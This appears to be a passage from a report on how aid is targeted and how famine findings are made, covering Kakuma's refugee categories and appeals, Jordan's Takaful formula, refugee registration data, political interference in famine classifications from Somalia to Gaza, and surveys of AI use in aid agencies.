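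The World Bank's 2024 survey of refugees, conducted before the sorting, suggests that many could not cope without aid. Only 6% of refugees in camps had work. In Kakuma, 85% were poor by an index that includes education, housing, employment and nutrition. Since only 15% were not poor, even a perfect sort that cut off 31% of people would have cut off more poor people than non-poor people. The camp was less uniform by income, with 49% living on less than $2.15 a day, which supports the agencies' view that some households could cope better than others. But aid made up about three-quarters of camp refugees' income, so some of those above that line would have fallen below it when the aid stopped.

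The cuts also made some records out of date. A shop counted as evidence that a family could support itself, but most shops depended on customers who paid with WFP's cash transfers. One shopkeeper told the Oxford researchers that about 90% of his sales had come from these transfers. He closed his shop after they stopped. Development and Cooperation interviewed Dominic Longolol, who lost his job as a Kenya Red Cross interpreter to the budget cuts. His family was in Category 4 and received nothing, so they lived on part of his mother's Category 2 ration.

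Such sharing was common. MacDonald (2025), in *Examining the Link between Aid, Integration, and Support for Refugees*, interviewed 18 refugee leaders in each of three rounds between May and October. The leaders described families in Categories 1 and 2 feeding neighbours in Categories 3 and 4, which prevented immediate starvation but left the most vulnerable with less. Sharing therefore reduced the harm from wrong classifications, but also some of the benefit of correct ones. The Oxford researchers found that people were becoming less willing to share, partly because it could reveal their category.

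The best policy for Kakuma was probably a small ration for everyone and a larger one for the worst-off, because it limits the damage from any single mistake. WFP moved towards this in late September, when new donor money let it pay people in Category 3 about $3.55 a month, meant to cover 20% of the food basket. MacDonald's interviewees said this restored some hope and slowed departures to South Sudan, though many who had left had sold their homes and were unlikely to return. The Oxford researchers argue that cutting off people who cannot support themselves may amount to forcing them back into danger, which refugee law forbids.

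By the end of the year WFP was feeding about 642,500 refugees in Kenya, down from 720,000. According to the World Bank's account of February 2026, the December rations were still in place. In October 2026 more than 3,500 tonnes of American wheat went to Kakuma, according to Great Bend Post's *USDA-purchased wheat reaches Kakuma refugee camp* (2026), a text from the wheat industry. If 300,000 people each received as much wheat per day as Category 1 had received in rice a year earlier, the shipment would last about two months. It helps with the shortage, but the article mentions no change to the categories.

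### Protests, deaths and blame

On 28 July 2025, after the ration cuts and just before the new system took effect, a demonstration in Kalobeyei turned violent. Joljol Yahya, a refugee and researcher who has lived in Kakuma for more than a decade, writes that protesters burned down a food distribution centre and that the authorities imposed a curfew for weeks. The Oxford researchers report that police killed at least two people during the protests, but Yahya says the number of deaths is unconfirmed. WFP's August brief mentions the violence but no deaths.

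WFP's annual report attributes the unrest to misinformation, political interference and uncertainty about rations. Omondi (2025), an official of Kenya's national human rights commission, blames the rollout in *Kenya's differentiated assistance in securing sustainable support for refugees and asylum seekers*. Omondi writes that poor data and badly planned consultation led to misclassification, and that refugees should have helped design the assessment. Yahya similarly says the agencies consulted most refugees only after designing the system. The 6,000 people in the World Bank's account may well have discussed what makes a household vulnerable without knowing that their answers would be used to stop someone's food.

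The protests had stopped by the autumn, but that is poor evidence of acceptance. MacDonald's interviewees said people stopped because armed police were present at food distributions and because they believed protest would change nothing. Some also felt less anxious once they understood the rules, so clearer information in June might have prevented some of the fear.

Accounts disagree about who was in charge. WFP's annual report says the Kenyan government's refugee department led the rollout of a framework it had developed with WFP, UNHCR and others. UNHCR's report also puts the government first. The Oxford researchers write that WFP split the refugees into categories, Yahya names UNHCR and WFP, and Omondi credits "development partners" working with the government.

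WFP's June brief, written before the violence, helps show who made each decision. The government ran the registration, WFP and UNHCR refined the categories, and WFP announced the rations. "The government led" therefore describes the registry fairly but is misleading about the whole process. The Oxford researchers place most of the blame on the donors, who decided how much food there was to divide. A mother in Category 3 would have had to complain to at least three institutions to challenge her record, the rule and the size of the ration.

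### How appeals worked in practice

The agencies had written good advice on appeals only nine months earlier. Their *Technical Brief on UNHCR-WFP Joint Appeals Processes for Targeted Assistance* (2024) tells country offices to answer appeals before changing anyone's aid, where possible, and to set aside money for people whose appeals succeed. If offices do not have enough time, they should consider continuing a family's aid until they have answered its appeal.

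In Kenya, WFP planned to tell families their categories in July and cut off the lower two in August. UNHCR, WFP and the refugee department ran a joint appeals system, which received more than 12,000 complaints. Some succeeded, and WFP planned an extra distribution in September for households that had moved to a higher category. But those families had already missed the August distribution, which was meant to last two months.

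WFP does not report how many of the 12,000 complaints succeeded. Its general feedback system closed 99% of the 19,654 cases it handled in 2025, but a case can count as closed once someone has explained a refusal. Yahya, who was affected by the categorisation, says complaint channels existed but were hard to use for someone with no income.

Results from other countries show why the missing number matters. UNHCR and WFP's *Technical Brief on UNHCR-WFP Joint Appeals Processes* (2024) describes earlier cases in which households outside the most vulnerable group could ask for a higher category:

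| Country | Appeals | Share of these households that appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of these households moved up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, from 2021 | 1,926 in six months | 16% | 71% | 11% |
| Mauritania, 2022 | 3,435 in three weeks | 41% | 60% | 25% |
| Uganda, from 2022 | 27,039 in four months | 23% | not given | not given |

In Mauritania, a quarter of the households first placed outside the top group moved up after appealing. The agencies answered the appeals before the new rations began, so no family lost meals because of a wrong record. In Uganda, where appeals opened with the first reduced distributions, the agencies hired about 50 extra staff but still faced major problems, partly because they hired a data manager too late. They had assumed that one caseworker could process four or five appeals a day. At that rate, 50 caseworkers would need almost 11 working weeks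 to process 12,000 complaints, and some families could wait that long without food.

Even a quick appeal may not help a family that the rules overlook. In all four countries in the brief, including Niger, appeals dealt with households that met the criteria but were affected by mistakes in recording or selection. UNHCR and WFP suggested that field staff and community representatives refer overlooked families for a home visit, but knew of no joint operation that had tried this.

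Many of the disputed cases in Kakuma began with missing data. MacDonald reports that many people in Category 3 had refused the first survey because they feared it would force them to become Kenyan citizens. If the agencies put these people in Category 3 because they hadn't answered the survey, the agencies treated a missing response as a sign of self-reliance. A new survey in October was meant to correct such errors, and more people took part.

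None of this shows how common misclassification was. The Oxford researchers' interviews suggest that it was widespread, and their examples show that the system could give an unemployed single mother nothing. But families with a grievance have more reason to talk to a researcher, and refugee leaders hear mostly from people with problems. Appeal results are biased in both directions, because some wronged families never appeal, and some appeals succeed only because the family's circumstances changed after the survey or the reviewer was lenient. To measure the error rate, independent enumerators would have to visit a random sample of families from every category, including the uncategorised 11%, without knowing which category each family was in. The World Bank's study would be a good starting point, because its interviewers had already spoken to thousands of refugee households twice before the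 sorting.

### Jordan's Takaful programme

Jordan's Takaful programme is closer to what people usually mean by an algorithm deciding who gets aid. The government's National Aid Fund runs the programme, which gives cash to poor citizens, with financing from the World Bank. Applicants must first meet basic conditions. A formula then uses 57 social and economic indicators to rank them by estimated poverty, and the fund pays as many of the poorest as its budget allows.

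In *Automated Neglect*, Human Rights Watch (2023) interviewed applicants and found that several indicators misrepresented their circumstances. Owning a car counted against a family even if they used it to carry water and could not always afford fuel. Electricity and water use also affected the ranking, although a poor family in a badly insulated house with old appliances may use more electricity than a richer one. Jordanian women who marry foreigners cannot pass on their citizenship, and the formula counted only citizens, so it underestimated the size of their households.

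The National Aid Fund declined to disclose all the indicators and their weights, saying they were internal and kept changing. The World Bank defended poverty targeting as a way to get the most from a limited budget and said it was compatible with the Bank's goal of social protection for everyone. Human Rights Watch wanted governments to move towards universal benefits. These would avoid the ranking errors but, on Takaful's budget, would mean much smaller payments, the same trade-off that WFP faced in Kakuma.

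Human Rights Watch's interviews, like those from Kakuma, show how a scoring system can go wrong but not how often. The Bank's point about cost is also hard to assess while the weights are secret, because outsiders cannot test whether removing the car from the formula, for example, would make the ranking better or worse.

Indicators of wealth can also mislead in emergencies. Scoring systems counted a car in Jordan and a shop in Kakuma as wealth, although the car's owner could not fill the tank and the shop had lost its customers. Secrecy makes such errors harder to correct in both places. But a welfare ministry serves its own citizens, has fairly stable records and can let people reapply. Old data and slow appeals do more harm in a camp, where incomes can collapse within a month and a refusal may leave a family with no food.

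### Registration data and state power

The fear of forced citizenship in Kakuma seems to have been unfounded, but refugees had some reason to wonder what the state would do with their answers. The registry belonged to the government, and WFP was helping to build a platform linking aid records to government systems. UNHCR told The Elephant, a Kenyan publication, that government registration staff could see the Kenyan refugee records they needed for their jobs, but not records created and managed elsewhere. The government can also remove people from the registration database. In December 2025 its checks led to the closure of about 38,000 individual records, according to UNHCR. Many were probably duplicates or belonged to people who had left, but a refugee whose record is closed by mistake could lose both food and legal protection.

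In Yemen, the dispute was over who would control aid recipients' data. WFP wanted to register people's fingerprints in areas held by the Houthi movement so that officials could not divert food by inventing or replacing recipients. The Houthi authorities objected that a foreign agency's control of the data would break Yemeni law and threaten national security. In June 2019, WFP suspended food aid for 850,000 people in and around the capital, Sana'a, but kept feeding malnourished children and pregnant and breastfeeding women. It resumed deliveries in August after the two sides reached an agreement.

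Both sides had a reasonable case, since authorities can use a list they control to reward supporters, and whoever holds a fingerprint database can use it to track people. But the 850,000 people who lost their food had no say in the dispute, and the agreement did not settle who would choose the recipients. In December 2023 WFP paused general food aid across the Houthi-held north, citing a shortage of money and the authorities' failure to agree on a plan to cut the number of people served from 9.5 million to 6.5 million.

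The most serious case involves the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority who fled mass killings by Myanmar's army in 2017. From 2018, UNHCR and the government of Bangladesh jointly registered them and gave them the identity cards they needed to receive aid. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported in *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* that Bangladesh had submitted at least 830,000 names to Myanmar's government, with photographs, thumbprints and other details, so that it could decide whom to let back.

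UNHCR denied wrongdoing. It said staff had explained the purposes of the exercise, asked permission to share the data and made clear that people would receive aid whatever they answered. Almost all of the 24 refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed remembered it differently. Some had been given a receipt with a box ticked to show that they agreed to the data being shared, but the receipt was in English, which they could not read.

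Twenty-four interviews are too few to show how many of the 830,000 refugees understood the question about sharing their data with Myanmar. Even a clear explanation might not have been enough, because people who need a card to eat may be afraid to refuse anything asked at the same desk. UNHCR could have asked the question at a separate interview, after everyone had a card. Bangladesh might then have had fewer names to send, but the refugees could have refused without fearing for their food.

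## When donors and governments disputed or stopped famine findings

Refugees in Kakuma who disagreed with their category could file an appeal, but a government that disagrees with a famine finding can refuse permits to surveyors or leave the working group, and a donor government can stop paying the analysts. Jean-Martin Bauer of WFP, in a text published by allAfrica, counts only five confirmed famines since he joined the agency in 2001: Somalia in 2011, South Sudan in 2017 and 2020, Sudan from 2024, and Gaza in August 2025. In four of them, whoever controlled the area or access to it rejected the finding. The exception was South Sudan in 2017, where the government's own statistics office announced the famine.

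Donors and governments that dispute a famine finding may be right, because famines tend to happen where data are worst and analysts may, for example, have the population wrong. Interference means using control over access, money or jobs to change or remove a finding instead of answering it with evidence. An official can raise a correct objection and also interfere, so each case below needs separate judgements about whether the objection was correct and whether the official interfered. Timing also matters, because outsiders can still debate a published report after a donor withdraws it, but they have no survey results to debate if soldiers turn back the survey team.

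### Somalia, 2011: a warning that donors believed

The analysis of southern Somalia in 2011 was unusually good. FSNAU, the country's food security analysis unit, was then a UN project, and the weak government in Mogadishu had little power to block its results. In August 2010 FSNAU and FEWS NET began to warn that La Niña, a Pacific cooling often linked to drought in East Africa, would probably bring poor rains. The rains at the end of that year failed, and in March 2011 the analysts said that famine was possible if the next rains failed too, which they did. The UN declared famine in two areas of the south on 20 July, and donors greatly increased their funding only after that.

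In a 2013 study commissioned by FSNAU and FEWS NET, Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson estimated that the crisis caused about 258,000 deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, including 133,000 among children under five. Roughly half of the deaths came before the declaration.

No major donor had disputed the forecasts. The hungriest areas lay in territory held by al-Shabaab, an armed group the United States had listed as a terrorist organisation in 2008. American charities feared prosecution if their food reached its fighters, and US aid to Somalia had fallen steeply. Al-Shabaab had banned WFP from its territory, and it dismissed the famine declaration as propaganda. The United States relaxed its rules in August 2011, two weeks after the declaration.

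Politics therefore began to matter at the response stage. Donors also had a less political reason to hesitate, because the March warning applied only if the rains failed, and they had not yet failed. That may excuse waiting until May, but it hardly excuses waiting until late July.

### Tigray, 2021: an analysis the government would not endorse

*The Politics of Information and Analysis in Famines and Extreme Emergencies* (2020), by Daniel Maxwell of Tufts University and Peter Hailey of the Centre for Humanitarian Change in Nairobi, uses case studies from Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria, Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen to examine how politics affects the collection and analysis of famine data. Missing data was a central problem, often because governments and armed groups decided where surveyors could go. The analysis required consensus, which let powerful members hold back a severe rating. Aid agencies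 sometimes censored themselves to protect their staff and their permission to work.

The research relied heavily on people who had taken part in these processes, so it is much better at explaining how pressure works than at measuring how much it changed the figures. The statistical audit of IPC counts found too many areas just below the crisis line. This fits Maxwell and Hailey's account, although groups can also be cautious without being pressured.

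War broke out in Ethiopia's northern Tigray region in November 2020. In June 2021, an IPC analysis put 353,000 people in Tigray and neighbouring areas in Phase 5, the most anywhere since Somalia in 2011. The Ethiopian government refused to endorse the analysis, and Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed told the BBC that there was no hunger in Tigray.

The data were open to question because fighting had kept surveyors out of much of the region, but the prime minister's answer did not address this. The analysts had estimated that 353,000 people were in households facing catastrophe but had not classified any area as a famine. Mark Lowcock, then the UN's most senior aid official, went further than the analysis and said there was famine in Tigray. The Famine Review Committee found a risk of famine in the following months if the fighting worsened and aid could not get through.

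Instead of letting in more surveyors, the Ethiopian government expelled seven senior UN officials in September for alleged meddling, and aid convoys faced what the UN called a de facto blockade. No second IPC analysis of Tigray followed during the war. Nobody ever established whether the region crossed the famine thresholds, and estimates of the deaths there still differ by hundreds of thousands. The government's refusal to endorse the June analysis did limited harm because the IPC published it anyway, but the lack of any later analysis did much more.

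### Sudan: six months to a finding for Zamzam

Zamzam, a camp for displaced people near El Fasher in Darfur, held several hundred thousand people when Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces went to war in April 2023. In February 2024 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières estimated that at least one child was dying there every two hours. The Famine Review Committee concluded on 1 August that famine was under way in the camp.

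Some of those six months went on a legitimate search for evidence. One charity's survey covers one place at one time, and fighting around El Fasher made another survey dangerous. But the government chaired the national working group that would normally have raised the question, and it did not accept that there was a famine. FEWS NET, which can publish without any government's agreement, carried out the analysis that the committee reviewed. The committee thought conditions in two neighbouring camps, Abu Shouk and Al Salam, were probably similar, but did not have enough data to classify them.

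Sudan's aid commission rejected the finding. In December 2024 the agriculture minister suspended the country's participation in the IPC and accused it of issuing unreliable reports that undermined Sudan's sovereignty. He wrote that the malnutrition data were out of date, that the analysis left out a good harvest, and that the IPC could not collect reliable data in territory held by the Rapid Support Forces. The old data and the lack of reliable data from that territory were real gaps. The harvest is a weaker objection, since grain in the east of the country does not feed a besieged camp in the west. None of these objections was a reason to leave a process that the government could have supplied with better data.

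The suspension came a day before the committee's next report, but the IPC still published it. The report found famine in five areas, including the two camps that had lacked data in August. In November 2025 the committee added El Fasher, which the Rapid Support Forces had just captured, and Kadugli, a besieged town in the south.

A government can therefore leave the IPC without stopping a classification, but it still strongly influences what anyone can measure. In 2026 Sudan's analysis covered only 56 of 195 localities and settlements for displaced people, according to FSNWG (2026), a working group of agencies that monitor hunger in East Africa. These places had about 8.3 million of the country's 47.5 million people. Earlier analyses had covered all of Sudan, so FSNWG warned that its regional total was probably too low and not comparable with previous ones. Readers who missed the warning could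 have mistaken the smaller total for an improvement.

The effect on the response was mixed. Two weeks after the Zamzam finding, the government agreed to reopen the Adré border crossing from Chad, the main route for food into Darfur. The finding probably added to the pressure, but peace talks were opening in Geneva at the same time. Colin Thomas-Jensen, who advised USAID, then the US aid agency, says FEWS NET's data also helped the agency organise airdrops in Sudan's Nuba Mountains in 2024 by showing which towns to supply (NPR, *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down*, 2026).

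### Gaza, December 2024: how many people were left

FEWS NET worked around a host government in Sudan, but in Gaza its own funder objected. By late 2024 an Israeli offensive had isolated Gaza's far north. According to Knickmeyer (2024), in *Aid groups concerned after U.S. says it pushed retraction of famine warning*, aid groups said Israel had let in only a dozen trucks of food and water since about October. In an alert published on 23 December, FEWS NET said it expected deaths from starvation and related illness to reach between two and 15 a day at some point between January and March unless Israel changed its policy.

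The next day Jack Lew, the US ambassador to Israel, called the alert irresponsible. FEWS NET had put the remaining civilian population at 65,000 to 75,000. Jewish Insider's *USAID-backed report about famine in Gaza taken down after criticism* reported that Lew said it was "in the range of 7,000-15,000". By that night FEWS NET had taken the alert down, and USAID, which funded the network, confirmed that it had asked for the retraction.

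FEWS NET had already said in its report that the finding held even if only 10,000 people remained. The forecast of two to 15 deaths a day seems to reflect this, because the famine threshold of two deaths per 10,000 people a day works out to two deaths among 10,000 people and 15 among 75,000.

A rough calculation shows how much the population matters. It assumes that each of the dozen trucks carried 20 tonnes of dry food and no water, and that everyone shared the food equally over 80 days:

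| Civilians remaining | Deaths a day at the famine threshold | Food per person a day |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 (ambassador's lowest figure) | 1.4 | 430 g |
| 10,000 (FEWS NET's test) | 2 | 300 g |
| 15,000 (ambassador's highest figure) | 3 | 200 g |
| 65,000 (FEWS NET's lower estimate) | 13 | 46 g |
| 75,000 (FEWS NET's upper estimate) | 15 | 40 g |

The argument over numbers, which former Human Rights Watch head Kenneth Roth called "quibbling", mattered because the amount of food per person varies more than tenfold across the table. At about 350 kilocalories per 100 grams, the food delivered would provide roughly 140 kilocalories a day for each of 75,000 people, or 1,500 for each of 7,000. Aid agencies plan for 2,100. Deliveries would have been inadequate at every population in the table, although families may also have had stores that the calculation leaves out. The network's claim covered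 most of Lew's range, but not populations below 10,000.

USAID had a reasonable case for more checking. It told Knickmeyer that it had seen the alert before publication, had pointed out discrepancies in the population estimates and had asked FEWS NET to make clear how they affected the forecast. If so, its concern predated the ambassador's outburst. A spokesperson also complained to Jewish Insider that the network had published without further review by a committee. There was a precedent for such a review in June 2024, when the Famine Review Committee examined an earlier FEWS NET finding of probable famine in northern Gaza and declined to accept it, largely because it was unsure how much food was arriving through private traders and bakeries.

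In June, though, the committee published its reasons and the earlier analysis stayed available for comparison, whereas in December USAID, the funder, asked for the analysis to be taken down. USAID could have published its own population estimate beside the alert or sent the alert to the committee. Scott Paul of the charity Oxfam America, who took no position on whether the data were right, accused the ambassador of using political power to undermine an expert agency. The dispute over the data was real, but his criticism holds whichever population figure was correct, because it concerns interference with publication.

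The retraction was also rather ineffective. The link to the alert still worked two days later, and news agencies had reported its figures around the world. The forecast was never fairly tested, because a ceasefire began on 19 January 2025 and far more food came in.

### Gaza, August 2025: how much proof a famine needs

The ceasefire collapsed in March 2025, and Israel blocked all aid to Gaza for about eleven weeks. On 22 August, after a review by the Famine Review Committee, the IPC classified Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, as in famine. It put more than half a million people across the Gaza Strip in Phase 5.

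Israel rejected the IPC's famine finding, which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called "an outright lie". Israeli officials argued that the IPC had lowered its malnutrition threshold from 30% to 15% to get the result, had too little evidence of deaths, and had relied on sources tied to Hamas while ignoring food entering the territory.

Those who complained about the threshold confused two measurements. The 30% threshold applies when surveyors compare children's weight with their height. Health workers can instead measure only the upper arm, which is quicker and needs no scales. Because this often identifies fewer children as malnourished, the IPC had already set a 15% threshold for arm measurements before the Gaza finding.

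Israel's point about deaths was stronger. Gaza Governorate had nearly a million people, so the famine threshold was almost 200 deaths a day from hunger and related disease. The health ministry in Gaza had recorded fewer than 300 deaths from malnutrition in the entire war. The committee reasoned that in a wrecked health system most such deaths go unrecorded or are recorded under another cause. IPC rules allow a famine classification on "reasonable evidence" when the data clearly show that an area has passed two of the three thresholds and analysts judge that it has probably passed the third. The committee's inference was reasonable, but someone who wanted direct proof of mortality could honestly disagree. Rudner's argument that the evidence required depends on how serious an error would be applies here, since the committee could not have had that proof until after the deaths had occurred.

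Israel also controlled access to much of the evidence it said was missing. It decided who could enter Gaza and kept foreign journalists out except on visits with the army. At the end of August, its foreign ministry demanded that the IPC withdraw the finding and said it would otherwise ask donors to stop funding the organisation.

The IPC did not withdraw its finding of famine in Gaza. One likely reason is that no single funder could order a retraction, as USAID had the previous December, because the IPC is a partnership of UN agencies, charities and regional bodies with several donors. In the UN Security Council, every member except the United States backed the IPC's work. After a new ceasefire in October let in more food, the IPC reported in December that no part of Gaza was still in famine. It would have had little reason to publish that if it were set on accusing Israel.

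### FEWS NET goes dark, and then selectively quiet

FEWS NET faced a larger threat in January 2025, a month after the Gaza retraction, when the new Trump administration froze foreign aid and the network's website went offline. According to Kent's *A US-run system alerts the world to famines*, USAID funded FEWS NET at the time, and a contractor, Chemonics, ran it and provided forecasts for more than 30 countries. One humanitarian official told Devex that the loss could be "devastating for vulnerable communities".

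The freeze hit thousands of programmes at once, so it is poor evidence that anyone wanted to hide a particular famine, although it did hide famines. FEWS NET (2025) announced its return in June after what it called a "brief pause". But the World Bank reports that the outage affected the February and June assessment rounds, two of the three that FEWS NET normally completes in a year. Maps for those months would have been most useful to agencies that were then deciding what to cut.

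The restored FEWS NET at first reported on embarrassing subjects. Center for Global Development's *The Famine Early Warning System is Back Online. Its Warnings Are Dire* quotes the network's first update, which said that starvation persisted in Sudan and was re-emerging in Gaza. But FEWS NET has published nothing on Gaza's hunger crisis since the autumn of 2025, NPR reports. The October ceasefire may have made the work seem less urgent, but it was still needed. In June 2026, World Food Programme's *New FAO-WFP report warns worsening hunger puts 13 hotspots at significant risk* still placed Palestine among the places of highest concern, along with Yemen and, newly, Somalia.

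Somalia was the next country to disappear from FEWS NET's published coverage. Citizen Digital's *Parts of Somalia face famine risk for first time since 2022* (2026) reported that the network had warned publicly in May 2026 that famine could emerge quickly in the south if the harvest failed. FEWS NET's June outlook, *Multiple areas across the south face a risk of Famine* (2026), also warned of possible extreme floods. In early August, Jeremy Konyndyk, a former USAID official who now runs the charity Refugees International, looked at the network's map on his way to Somalia and found the country shaded plain grey. On 14 August FEWS NET published its regular outlook on food aid needs without Somalia, Afghanistan or Yemen.

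Shah (2026), in *Statement From Dr. Rajiv J. Shah, President of The Rockefeller Foundation*, said 38.1 million people in the three countries were expected to face crisis-level hunger or worse. He ran USAID during the 2011 Somali famine.

The State Department, which took over from USAID, told NPR that the network's coverage of a country had always depended on need, access, cost and "policy priorities", among other things. Need cannot explain the choice of Afghanistan, Yemen and Somalia. Earlier in the year FEWS NET (2026) had projected that 115 to 125 million people in the countries it covered would need food aid in December, with more than a tenth of them in Yemen and another 5% to 10% in Afghanistan. It expected needs to be lower than the year before in Afghanistan, similar in Yemen and higher in Somalia, so a fall in need could explain at most the choice of Afghanistan.

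Lack of access is not a convincing reason either, because FEWS NET had published a detailed outlook for Somalia in June, as well as one for Yemen, *Seasonal gains insufficient to improve Emergency (IPC Phase 4) outcomes* (2026). Cost is a possible reason, but the department gave no figures, which leaves "policy priorities" as the remaining explanation.

Konyndyk thinks the administration did not want its own analysts "documenting the damage of their own decisions". His explanation is consistent with American aid decisions in the three countries. The State Department ended all American food aid to Afghanistan and Yemen in early 2025, according to Devex's *Why ending US food aid to Afghanistan, Yemen threatens national security*. Devex reports that Jeremy Lewin, the official in charge of foreign assistance, justified barring money for both countries by saying the government would not let taxpayers'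 money reach terrorist groups. Washington froze nearly all humanitarian aid to Somalia in January 2026, after accusing Somali officials of seizing food and destroying an American-funded WFP warehouse.

Cost-cutting could also explain this pattern. A government that sends no food to a country has less use for a forecast of how much food the country needs, so an official looking for savings might cut that forecast first. Without internal documents, outsiders cannot tell whether the motive was to save money or to conceal information. Either way, the donor's decision to stop helping removed the evidence of what followed, and other donors lost a forecast they had no part in cancelling.

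On 31 August, a week after Shah's statement, the State Department told NPR that reporting on all three countries would resume in September. The department attached the condition that it would keep checking whether programmes used limited resources to serve "foreign policy priorities". Such a quick reversal suggests that neither access nor money had been a serious obstacle. It is unclear whether the reports returned on schedule.

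FEWS NET separates its findings from the government's views with a disclaimer on its website that its information "is not official U.S. Government information". The disclaimer means the State Department does not have to defend a famine warning, but it does not shield the analysts from the department.

Other monitors kept reporting. In September the IPC reported a new risk of famine in Somalia, and in October the IPC's *AFGHANISTAN* (2026) recorded the highest acute malnutrition ever measured there for that time of year. The IPC usually needs the host government's cooperation and FEWS NET needs one donor's money, so the two systems are vulnerable to different people. FEWS NET started the review that confirmed famine in Zamzam against the wishes of Sudan's government, and the IPC kept reporting on Somalia after the US government had stopped. Michelle Jurkovich, who studies food aid policy at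 the University of Massachusetts Boston, told NPR that a system loses its credibility if governments can "put their thumb on the scale", including by deciding where analysts may collect data. Having two systems with different funders makes such interference harder, and merging them to save money would remove that protection.

### Whether an automated forecast would have escaped

Shah sees satellite images, AI, mobile phones and locally collected data as the basis of a warning system that political changes could not easily disrupt. An automated forecast would have avoided some of the pressure in these cases, because a model does not depend on visas or a seat on a working group. It could have produced a monthly estimate for Zamzam from February 2024 without anyone's consent. In tests on past crises, some models lost little accuracy when researchers withheld a district's previous official rating,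 which is roughly the situation after a government leaves the IPC.

Somebody still has to choose a program's inputs. A program forecasting hunger in northern Gaza in December 2024 would have needed a population figure, and choosing 7,000 rather than 75,000 would have changed its estimate of food per person about tenfold. Lew could have attacked that figure just as he attacked the analysts'. But if the program had been open, he could have entered his own number, and everyone would have seen whether it still warned of famine. FEWS NET offered one such test, using a population of 10,000. A published calculation would have let people test any figure, including those below 10,000, which FEWS NET's statement left unresolved.

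Interference at earlier stages also affects a model's results. The World Bank runs a partly automated forecast of food insecurity that uses FEWS NET's ratings among its inputs. Because of the 2025 outage, the Bank's April 2026 estimate for the previous year included only one of the three regular assessment rounds. Its staff concluded that "no amount of algorithmic sophistication" can settle whether conditions are changing when the basic information is missing. In Tigray, where phone lines, banks and roads were cut, a model could have used satellite images of fields and burned villages, but not prices, clinic records or deaths. Anyone training a later model would also have to decide whether to label Tigray a famine, which is still unsettled.

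Whether a famine finding is published depends more on who owns the system than on whether analysts or algorithms produce it. A funder can shut down an automated system as easily as it can cancel a contract with analysts, and probably with less publicity, because there are no analysts to contact reporters. HungerMap belongs to WFP, whose largest donor has long been the United States. Automation helps if several organisations in different countries run copies of the same open model, publish on fixed dates and archive every forecast. A missing country would then be obvious within days, and the other copies could supply the forecast. FEWS NET's analysts could have much of the same protection if their contract set the publication dates and let the funder attach objections but not remove a report.

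Automation would have helped least in Somalia in 2011. Donors had the forecast and believed it, but they waited because they feared that food would reach al-Shabaab. A more accurate model might have produced the forecast in February instead of March, but the American rules that kept charities away would have been the same.

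## What surveys and tests show about AI use inside aid agencies

The forecasting models and scoring formulas described so far each do one job. Many aid workers now also use general-purpose AI, mainly chatbots such as ChatGPT, which will attempt almost any task described in words, including choosing who gets aid. Aid workers seem to use it mostly for writing, translation and analysis. The main surveys and tests contain no case in which such a model set an aid allocation, though some uses of AI come close.

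How close a model comes to deciding who gets aid depends on how much of the choice people leave to it. Suppose an agency has 500 applications and money for 200 families. A caseworker who asks a chatbot to summarise each application gets advice and still makes the choice. If the chatbot ranks the 500 families by need, the caseworker can still change the order. If the agency pays the first 200 and nobody checks the list, the model has in effect made the decision. A busy office can move from ranking to decision without changing its software, because nobody has time to read 500 files.

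### What aid workers report

The largest surveys come from the Humanitarian Leadership Academy, which trains aid workers, and Data Friendly Space, a charity that builds data tools. The first, *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence in 2025?* (2025), had 2,539 respondents in 144 countries and territories. The follow-up, *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026), had 1,729.

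| Share of respondents who | May–June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| have used AI for work | 93% | 95% |
| use it daily or weekly | 70% | 75% |
| say their organisation has a formal AI policy | 22% | 23% |
| say their organisation has widely integrated AI | 8% | 9% |
| think AI has made operations more efficient | 47% | 65% |
| think AI has led to better decisions | 38% | 54% |

The most common tasks in both years were writing and editing, research, summarising information and translation. In 2026 fewer than 10% used AI for coding, machine learning, forecasting or satellite images. About 30% used AI agents, which take actions on a person's behalf, but the published results do not show what those actions were.

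The 95% figure is almost certainly too high for aid workers as a whole. Both surveys relied on volunteers, and the banner for the second, shown in Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *Tracking trends in humanitarian AI adoption*, read "How are humanitarians using AI in 2026?" Someone who never uses AI has little reason to respond to that question. If 600 of 1,000 aid workers use AI, and one in five users responds but only one in fifty non-users, the respondents will be 120 users and eight non-users. The survey result would then be 94%, when the true figure is 60%. Collecting more responses in the same way would not correct this. The organisers acknowledged in 2025 that recruiting through their own networks, especially the users of an online learning platform, had probably attracted people with better digital skills and a more positive view of technology.

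The two surveys also reached different groups, so the 18-point rise in the share of respondents who think AI makes operations more efficient may reflect better models, more practice or a change in who replied.

The policy figure is more informative, although it counts respondents rather than organisations. In 2026 only 13% of people in local organisations reported a formal policy, against 31% in international charities and 39% in UN agencies. In 2025 only 21% of the 317 senior leaders reported one, about the same share as everyone else, which suggests that the figures aren't low simply because junior staff hadn't heard of their employer's policy.

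### AI that arrives in a software update

An agency can also start using AI without anyone deciding to. Coppi's *Reinventing humanitarian aid procurement for the age of AI* (2026), which drew on 70 interviews for the digital rights group Access Now, found that AI usually enters organisations through updates and add-ons to software they already have. Coppi calls this "unstructured integration rather than formal adoption". Staff can easily notice a chatbot, but they may not know they are using some AI features in ordinary data software, and they never see others that run deep in a cloud system.

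A supplier can add AI to software that an aid agency already uses without any manager at the agency approving it. For example, if the supplier of a complaints database adds a model that sorts complaints by urgency, the model influences whose complaint staff read first. Access Now's *Buyer beware* describes a similar case at an American nonprofit, where a product update switched on AI features in its chatbot, which began giving vulnerable users misleading and even harmful answers.

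Coppi partly blames purchasing rules under which agencies compare prices only at the time of sale, although the products keep changing afterwards. He advises agencies to assume that any outside system may contain algorithms, especially if they cannot audit it.

His interviews cannot show how common this is, and some of the interviewees worked in universities, government or private companies. Access Now also campaigns on these issues, and its broad definition of algorithmic tools includes ordinary statistics. But the mechanism is plausible, and surveys can miss it because people cannot report AI they don't know they are using. The surveys therefore probably overstate deliberate use and miss much of the unknowing use.

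### How close AI comes to allocation

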